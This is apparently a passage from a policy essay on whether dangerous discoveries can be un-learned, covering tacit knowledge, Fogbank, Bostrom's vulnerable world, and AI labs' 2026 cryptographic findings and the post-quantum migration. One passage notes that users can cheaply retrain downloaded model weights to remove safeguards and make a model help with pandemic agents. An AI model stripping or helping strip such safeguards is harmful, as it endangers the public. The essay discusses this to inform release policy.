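Most writers on the subject assume that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. As one group of American scholars put it, "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that this is only partly true. MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* gives the full argument in a chapter written with Spinardi, and their article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises it for newspaper readers.

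They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since nobody learns it from a list of instructions. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Explicit knowledge that is widely stored will survive anything short of a social catastrophe.
2. Designing and building a nuclear weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together.
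3. If nobody practises those skills for long enough, perhaps two generations, they will die with the people who had them.
4. Anyone who wanted the weapon after that would have to reinvent much of it, and this would not necessarily be easier than inventing it was.

Some Stone Age skills have been lost and later relearned. Archaeologists have taught themselves to make flint tools, but nobody can be sure that they strike the stone as the original makers did.

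Mackenzie and Spinardi cite attempts to copy the first American bomb as evidence on weapons. Soviet designers had a detailed description of the bomb by June 1945 and tried simply to reproduce it, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also took longer.

These delays are hard to interpret. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing skills explain only part of the four years. Britain does not fit their argument well because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb and brought some tacit knowledge home. If Britain was slow anyway, money, materials and industry must have mattered too.

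MacKenzie gives three reasons not to overstate the case for uninvention. People who know that a task is feasible will try harder and aim better. Some of the relevant skills survive in other industries, such as civilian nuclear power. And there may be cruder routes that need less skill than the historical programmes did. MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and somewhat steadies an unstable situation. After a long enough gap, inspectors and intelligence agencies might notice an attempt to rebuild before it succeeded. This claim, that relearning can be too slow to be useful, is much more plausible than the claim that relearning is impossible.

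This framing removes some of the disagreement. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* quotes an analyst named Ford, who accepts that nobody may be able to erase the knowledge, as Jonathan Schell argues. But Ford thinks that relearning the work after a long absence can be "terribly hard". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as something governments can increase by dismantling a system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs, of which tacit knowledge is only one part.

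Another objection is that people can get rid of a technology without forgetting it. Common Dreams' *Not stuck with nuclear weapons* points out that people ignore tools that are no longer useful. Edward Teller wanted to dig harbours with hydrogen bombs, and the idea is still documented, but nobody is doing it. The argument is fair for bad ideas but less reassuring for weapons that governments still find useful.

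Neither argument fits ritonavir. Abbott still had the written procedure for Form I and staff who had run it for years, so it had lost no knowledge of either kind when the process stopped working. People could not get rid of Form II by ignoring it, because it kept growing whether or not anyone had a use for it.

### Fogbank

The United States has since run something close to an unplanned test of whether know-how lasts. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, later closed the plant, and then needed more to refurbish the warheads.

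The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible, had trouble making it again. Auditors at the GAO, which investigates spending for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the agency had spent $69 million on the production problems. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was delayed by a year. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes the auditors' explanation that the agency had kept few records and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

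The agency eventually succeeded. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. This is the maker's own judgement, and outsiders can't check it because the material is secret.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* highlights the technical explanation published in a Los Alamos journal. The original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern processing removed. If the first makers did not know that the impurity mattered, they could not have written this down or taught it to an apprentice. Unrecognized impurities may also have been essential to some lost crystal forms, such as progesterone Form II, whose old and impure sample lasted for half a century.

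Fogbank is good evidence that know-how can fade within about twenty years, even in a rich organisation with strong reasons to keep it. It is also evidence that such a loss need not be permanent, because renewed effort brought the material back. Missing expertise may not have caused the whole delay. A commentator at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the auditors as blaming bad planning and management at least as much. The auditors did find that the agency had a plan to avoid such problems but did not carry it out effectively. Without a figure for what the original work cost, we also can't use the case to test MacKenzie's suggestion that relearning may be as hard as inventing.

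### Information hazards and the vulnerable world

If people can't reliably forget a dangerous discovery, they might try to keep it from spreading. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Detailed data such as a blueprint can be hazardous. A general idea can be too, because a capable developer may be able to work out the details. Even the news that something is possible may be enough to prompt a new attempt, a point MacKenzie also makes. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to an already published fact can raise the risk by saving an adversary the trouble of searching.

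Secrecy can therefore backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. Bostrom also says that his list of information hazards does not weigh harms against benefits, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Abbott's paper on ritonavir gave competitors a process for making each crystal form, which was a hazard to Abbott under Bostrom's definition but helped nearly everyone else.

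*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is a later and more pessimistic paper. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since we cannot un-invent a technology. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

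Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless they change how the world is governed. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He considers the present system vulnerable because states cannot reliably stop every individual, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

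The main illustration is a made-up history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, sees the danger and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the secret. Even if he says nothing, other scientists will discover it independently. The secret also becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If 100 people know it and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%.

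Bostrom's argument is largely compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's, because the weapon he imagines takes almost no skill to build and so leaves no tacit knowledge to lose. They disagree about which real technologies resemble it. The more of the work of building a technology can be written down, the less anyone can rely on its being forgotten.

Bostrom also considers accidents. In one, a physics experiment starts a self-sustaining conversion of ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. This is the paper's closest parallel to ice-nine, with the whole Earth as the continuous medium. Physicists' analysis puts the chance of this at negligible, but Bostrom thinks a hidden flaw in that analysis is a more likely danger than bad luck. American scientists made such an error in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons and it yielded 15. They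 had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

The danger from a discovery may end even if nobody can undo the discovery. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes when people develop adequate protection or lose the ability to use the technology. Abbott developed such protection by redesigning its capsule, so the new crystal still existed but no longer mattered much.

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to find a technology that makes their own extinction nearly inevitable. He allows for many positions in between. He also points out that danger depends on circumstances as well as physical law. For example, whether a germ can start a pandemic depends on people's immune systems. This is a problem for the urn metaphor because each ball has a fixed colour, while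 the same invention could be ruinous in one decade and manageable in the next.

The remedies may also become permanent. Bostrom argues that a general defence would need very effective surveillance and much stronger global governance, but he leaves open whether it would be worth the drawbacks. He quotes a warning that a surveillance system, once established, "would be difficult to dismantle". A government could end up with a permanent system built to guard against a permanent danger that never arises.

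We can't learn much about how well scientific secrecy works from the known attempts at it. Bostrom describes scientists' known attempts to censor themselves as mostly half-hearted and ineffectual, but concedes that a fully successful attempt might leave no public trace. Judging by the known cases would therefore make secrecy look less effective than it is, much as counting published disappearances makes crystal forms look more fragile than they are.

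### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how irreversibility should affect a decision, such as whether to develop wild land, which is hard to restore. If an act cannot be undone and better information is coming, keeping the choice open is worth something, even to a person who does not mind risk. Economists call this option value.

Suppose a company can start a new process that might seed its factory with an unwanted crystal form. Starting now earns 10 this year. Next year the process earns another 10 with probability 0.7 or loses 40 with probability 0.3. If the company waits a year, it gives up the first 10 but learns which outcome to expect.

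| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, with no way to stop | 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 | 5 |
| Wait, then start only after good news | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Start now, and stop without loss after bad news | 10 + 0.7 × 10 | 17 |

Waiting is better than starting now by 2, because it gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 12. Starting now is still better than doing nothing, by 5. The possible gain next year doesn't affect the comparison between starting and waiting, since the company collects it either way. With these figures, waiting is better than an irreversible start only if the chance of the bad outcome is above 25%.

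Being able to stop is worth much more than waiting, and stopping does not have to be free. If stopping costs c, starting now is worth 17 − 0.3c, which beats waiting as long as c is below about 33. Even if the clean-up were nearly as expensive as the disaster, the company could still do better by starting at once. So it matters a lot whether "irreversible" means impossible to undo or expensive to undo.

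Waiting means losing the first year's gain, and in this example a gain of 13 instead of 10 would be enough to make an immediate start the better choice. With a medicine, waiting may harm the patients who go without it, and some of that harm is irreversible too.

The company may also learn nothing by waiting. In that case it should not start in the second year, because the expected value of starting would be −5. Waiting is therefore worth 7 multiplied by the chance that the company learns the answer during the year, and it beats an irreversible start only if that chance is above about 71%. Some questions can be answered only by acting. A company can calculate the solubility of a predicted crystal in advance, but it has to try growing the crystal to find out how readily it grows. A small trial in a separate building, which the company can shut down, may then be better than either waiting or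 starting at full scale.

A company that waits can't control its competitors. If one of them makes the same crystal and contaminates a shared supplier, the company may suffer the loss without having benefited from the discovery. People in this position often decide that they might as well go first. Bostrom replies that they overlook timing, since even a month's delay can help if the danger lasts only until someone develops a defence. He adds that a scientist whose work made no difference to the date of a discovery would be wasting time and money on it.

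## Should some AI findings be treated as permanent?

If a company waits, somebody else may make the discovery first. AI makes this more likely, because several companies now apply similar systems to the same problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) recounts how the AI company OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one night in October 2026, solving 372 major open problems in mathematics. Most of those results threaten nobody. But on 5 December, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies are keeping the details secret. Everyone who relies on encryption now has to decide whether to plan as if those details will become public and can't be made secret again.

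### The argument

The case for planning that way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall a finding that is short and easy to check once it is widely known.
2. Other groups with similar AI will soon make the same finding, so secrecy only buys time.
3. Recovery works best if it starts before the finding spreads.
4. People should therefore plan for some findings as permanent from the day somebody makes them.

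"Permanent" here means that no realistic effort to ban or conceal the finding could remove it from general knowledge while the systems it threatens are still in use. The harm may end while the finding is still known.

A short finding is very easy to copy. If it is also easy to check, people can test it even when the source is anonymous, so a government cannot suppress it by discrediting the source. Such a finding also requires little of the tacit skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi expected to die out among bomb designers. Fogbank was the opposite case, because its original makers may not have known which impurity mattered.

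AI-generated proofs are often easy to check, because the labs publish many of them in a form that the program Lean can verify. An outright break of a cipher is also easy to check, since anyone can run it and see whether it works. Judging a claim that an attack has become slightly faster takes more expertise.

A made-up example shows the value of an early start. Suppose one lab finds a weakness in a cipher, and four other groups each have a 2% chance per month of finding it. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 62% within a year and 95% within three years. The table shows how many months, on average, another group knows the weakness while the old cipher is still in use.

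| Time needed to replace the cipher | Start when another group finds the weakness | Start on the day of the first finding |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 36 months | About 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | About 4 months |

Starting at once saves about a year of exposure if the replacement takes three years. Doing the work faster saves even more. The late-start scenario is also optimistic, because in it defenders notice immediately when another group finds the weakness.

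The example treats the four groups as independent, but they may not be. Similar models could all miss the same weakness for years, then all find it within weeks of each other after the next improvement.

### Ten days in October

The best-documented recent test of rediscovery comes from theoretical computer science. In the 3-SAT problem, a computer must decide whether any choice of values for *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed *c* above zero. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

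On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false. According to Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), ignoring constants. Since log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*.

Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. The company describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. If Anthropic had kept the algorithm secret, the secret would have lasted ten days. The two discoveries may have been less or more than ten days apart, because OpenAI's model could have found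 the proof at any time up to the release date.

The proof spread even faster once it was public. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version. Their papers are not rediscoveries, because they already knew the answer, but they show that trying to recall the proof would have been hopeless within two days.

The episode is good evidence that rediscovery can be very quick, but poor evidence of how quick it usually is. The hypothesis was a famous target, and any lab testing its models on open problems would probably have tried it. A weakness in obscure software might take much longer to be found a second time. There is also a selection effect, because two labs publishing the same theorem in the same week makes news, while nobody hears about a finding that only one lab has made. OpenAI's models solved fewer than 10% of the problems they were given in the October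 release, so having a capable model does not guarantee any particular result.

### Secrets that lasted longer

Cryptographers have kept important findings secret for years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now known as RSA. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found it independently in 1977. By 1974 designers at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a general technique for analysing ciphers, and kept it secret after talking to the US National Security Agency. Academic researchers published it in 1990.

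So secrecy delayed public knowledge of the discovery by four years in one case and about sixteen in the other. IBM also used its head start to make the cipher that became a US government standard resistant to the technique. Such long delays seem less likely now, since far more people study ciphers and a lab can run many copies of a model on one problem. But the two cases are a reason to doubt that every secret discovery will become public within days or weeks.

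In other cases knowledge was not the main obstacle. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) recalls that the bomb designer Ted Taylor spoke of a way to make a nuclear weapon that was too simple to describe safely. At least two people later developed plausible designs, but as far as anyone knows nobody built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. Nielsen's other example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists working towards them publicly stopped after concluding that the work was too dangerous. The idea is still in print, but making the organism would take years of skilled laboratory work.

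A government facing a finding of this kind cannot take back the idea, but it can guard the material or equipment needed to use it. Computing power, the bottleneck for breaking encryption, is a weaker one because it gets cheaper every year and almost anyone can buy it.

### The weaknesses in encryption

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line, even if they have never communicated. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve the ones in common use, so the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum standards, that use different mathematics. Governments had begun moving to them for that reason alone. In the autumn, the NSA (2026) announced measures to protect national security systems from quantum computers.

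AI then gave them a second reason. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the labs had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that protects encrypted data. They had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

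In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, that they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that they are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses promptly to the government, have restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They do not say whether they found the same weaknesses, so this is weaker evidence of rediscovery than the 3-SAT algorithm, but the two labs did reach findings of the same kind within months of each other.

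On 30 November Anthropic published separate papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the NSA's warning of 2 December as a response to those papers. The joint statement, which came out three days later, says that the government was referring to the unpublished weaknesses and that the two sets of findings are unrelated.

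It is also unclear whether the government tried to stop the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both labs to halt such work and leave anything further to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every lab complied. The joint statement does not mention such a request. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

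If officials did ask for a pause, they could have done so without believing the secret would last. VandeHei writes that one of their fears was that China could steal the work. A pause leaves less to steal and gives defenders more time to replace the old cryptography.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure, with time to prepare defences before the details come out, but argues that discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few labs and that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making them (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, though many cryptographers without that interest would say the same.

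Her argument shows that a pause cannot be the whole plan, but a pause could still help. If adversaries are a year behind, a few months could matter. But the same research also tests the new standards that are replacing the old ciphers. If Anthropic had stopped all its cryptographic work in the summer, perhaps nobody would have examined the mathematics of those standards in the same way before governments came to depend on them. The best case is therefore for pausing only attempts to turn known weaknesses in old ciphers into working attacks.

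### Replacing the old ciphers

Hale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, sets out the steps that the NSA recommends. In plainer terms, an organisation should:

1. List every place where it uses cryptography.
2. Move its internet connections to TLS 1.3, a recent version of the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities, which vouch for the keys that everyone else uses.
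4. Replace the certificates and software-signing keys that depend on the old algorithms.
5. Update software and firmware (the software built into a device) to use the new algorithms.
6. Decide what to do with equipment that it cannot upgrade, and watch for weak cryptography still in use.

The inventory comes first because nobody can replace a cipher they don't know they have. New certificate authorities have to come before new certificates because a strong key is of little use if an attacker can forge the signature that certifies it.

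Equipment with its cryptography fixed at the factory comes last on the list but needs attention early. Such a device checks new firmware against a key built into its hardware, and the owner may be unable to change that key. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The cheapest remedy is to stop buying such equipment. Otto writes that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

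Much of the migration to post-quantum cryptography is still to be done. One security company's chief executive told Hale that 95% of the certificates it sees across its customers still use RSA-2048, an older standard, and that none are post-quantum. An executive order has moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google aims for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Their new schedule is probably the most informative public sign of how seriously they take the findings, although young software companies can also move faster than a government.

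Abbott recovered the ritonavir capsule partly because it already had a liquid on sale and a new capsule nearly finished. Encryption has had similar luck, because cryptographers designed the post-quantum standards to resist quantum computers, and the standards happen to avoid these weaknesses too. But they are not perfectly safe. Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the long-run mathematics of the two lattice standards, although Goldwasser says the new attack would need astronomically large quantum computers.

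Organisations can hedge against that doubt with hybrid key exchange, which combines an old method with a new one so that an eavesdropper has to break both. They can also build systems that let engineers swap one algorithm for another within weeks. This resembles Abbott's decision to design a capsule that worked with either crystal form.

### Traffic that somebody has already recorded

A new cipher protects only the messages encrypted with it. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it, and switching ciphers later won't protect the copies they already have.

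The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule of thumb for who should worry. Let *x* be the number of years a message has to stay secret, *y* the years until the sender has changed to a new cipher, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old one. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some messages will become readable too soon. Suppose a hospital needs its records to stay secret for 20 years and finishes changing ciphers in 2030, but an attacker can break the old cipher from 2035. A record that the attacker copied in 2029 should have stayed secret until 2049, but becomes readable 14 years early.

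The hospital can't prevent this by migrating faster after 2029. It can reduce the harm by changing any passwords in the old messages and warning the people most at risk. Organisations should also look again at past thefts of encrypted data that seemed harmless because the thief could not read it. Some secrets lose their value, such as a company's results once it has published them, but others, such as a person's medical history or an informant's name, may stay dangerous for decades.

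Digital signatures are easier to protect. An attacker who records a signature has nothing secret to read later, and can forge one only after breaking the signature scheme. If every device has stopped trusting the old signatures by then, most of the danger is gone.

### Flaws with patches, and weights without them

Most security findings are easier to recover from than a weakness in the mathematics of a cipher. The maker of a flawed program can issue a patch. People will still know how to exploit the flaw, but that knowledge is useless against patched machines. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote in an open letter that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories also thought that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses,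 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. They were worried about timing, since a patch works only if people install it before an attack.

Released model weights are at the other extreme. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers a model has learned, can run the model on their own computers. A company can withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards if it offers the model only through its own servers, but not once people have downloaded the weights. Safeguards inside the weights offer limited protection, because users can retrain the model. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an existing open model far more helpful in generating agents that could cause a pandemic.

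| Finding or release | Stays in circulation | People can still repair | Nobody can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | How to exploit it | Every machine that gets the patch | Data already stolen |
| Broken cipher | The mathematics | New messages, with a new cipher | Secrecy of recorded messages |
| Downloaded weights | The model itself | Whatever it might be used to attack | The developer's control of the copies |

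Releasing a model's weights need not be disastrous, since most models cannot do anything catastrophic, and an old model matters less once everyone has better ones. But it deserves more care than selling access to a model, because the developer cannot take the weights back.

### How far the crystals resemble this

Ritonavir and encryption are similar enough for the comparison to be useful, but they differ in ways that affect the plan.

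| | Ritonavir Form II | Weaknesses in encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A first crystal, formed by accident | Labs testing what their models could do |
| Carrier | Seeds, probably in bulk drug or on equipment | Files, people, theft or independent rediscovery |
| Speed | Five or six weeks to reach every site | Potentially hours after publication |
| Detection | A failed dissolution test | Perhaps none |
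| Substitutes | A liquid, then a redesigned capsule | Post-quantum standards |
| Human choice | None needed once a seed arrived | Somebody has to decide to mount an attack |

Abbott's capsule was safe in practice until the first crystal of Form II formed. The weaknesses in encryption, according to the joint statement, existed before anyone found them. Declining to look would have left them for somebody else to find. Deliberate searching is therefore easier to defend in cryptography than in a drug factory, where a successful search creates the hazard.

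Seeds also spread less easily than files, which people can copy perfectly and send any distance. A factory in another country could plausibly have avoided Form II for years, but no country can count on keeping out a published proof. The crystal cases offer only a loose parallel to rediscovering a finding, because Abbott's investigators could not produce Form II again without seeds.

A drug company can detect a failure more easily than people protecting encrypted data can. Abbott's test was slow, but it caught ten bad batches. Someone who copies encrypted traffic and reads it years later may leave no sign, so defenders cannot wait for a failure before they act.

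A weakness in a cipher is easier to contain than a new crystal form, because the weakness does nothing until a person uses it, while the crystal can spread without anyone intending it. Laws, treaties and the fear of retaliation can influence whether people use the weakness, and fewer people can attempt an attack that needs enormous computing power.

### Irreversibility as a test in lab policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a criterion close to irreversibility. The company tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion covers harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly remedy, so a sudden harm can meet it even if people could repair the damage afterwards. It does not depend on whether anyone could take back the information, model or access that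 led to the harm.

The labs do stage some releases. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company can later widen or end such access.

Anthropic's handling of its cryptographic findings suggests a more useful test: whether something important depends on a finding staying unknown. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described weaknesses in HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, and in a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any production system, so publishing them did not harm defenders and warned them against a weak design. The company is withholding the methods behind the findings it disclosed in December, which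 do affect cryptography in use. Both sets of findings would be equally impossible to recall, but only the second includes information that needs to stay unknown to protect systems in use.

### Objections

Most findings are harmless or useful, and a label like "permanent" could make people afraid of all of them. The 3-SAT algorithm, for example, is about as permanent as a finding can be, but it has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even its better version just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow and Gasarch predict that no version will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems. Even discoveries of weak ciphers can be good news. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer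 Matthew Green, who thought there had never been a better time for AI to become good at testing ciphers, since the world is choosing new ones anyway.

This is a good reason to keep the label narrow. A finding should need special planning only if (1) a stranger could use it from a written description, (2) something people rely on depends on the finding staying unknown, and (3) replacing that thing would take longer than the secret is likely to last. The 3-SAT algorithm and the HAWK result both fail the second condition. An ordinary software flaw usually fails the third. The unpublished weaknesses in encryption probably meet all three, although outsiders cannot judge how easy they would be to use.

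A permanent fact also need not cause permanent harm, as with Abbott's redesigned capsule. The plan is meant to achieve the same for the old ciphers. Once nobody uses them, their weaknesses will matter mainly to historians and to anyone with old recordings of encrypted traffic.

Nielsen describes a more general alternative: allow innovation and respond to problems as they appear. This has worked for thousands of technologies, and planning years ahead for every conceivable danger would be hopeless. But it depends on responding faster than the damage occurs. Replacing the world's encryption takes years, while a short proof showing how to break it could spread worldwide in an afternoon. Nielsen also doubts that the approach will keep working if AI speeds up discovery much more than it speeds up institutions.

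The risk that people will misuse the label is harder to answer. A lab in a hurry could justify publishing now by saying that the finding will come out anyway, even though a short delay can help people who are replacing a cipher. A government could justify controlling the whole field in secret by saying that a finding can never be taken back, even though defenders need much of that information. According to VandeHei, the administration has already rejected or pulled back several models and keeps much of this scrutiny out of public view, so excessive secrecy is a real possibility.

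Some rules would help. A lab could quickly tell the public that a weakness exists and how to protect against it while withholding the method, which is roughly what happened in December. It could also set a date to review the secrecy and let outside cryptographers examine the evidence. But however "permanent" is defined, a lab that wants an excuse can usually find one.

Abbott did recover Form I of ritonavir, which counts against confident claims of permanence. Similarly, a cipher that AI has weakened but not broken might stay usable with longer keys, and Goldwasser advises choosing key sizes that leave room for better attacks.

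But Form II never went away, and the plan that got the capsules back into pharmacies assumed it was permanent. If a similar assumption about encryption turns out to be too pessimistic, the main harm will be a rushed migration that quantum computers required anyway. The same mistake could do far more harm where no replacement is ready, or where the precaution is to give up a useful line of research.
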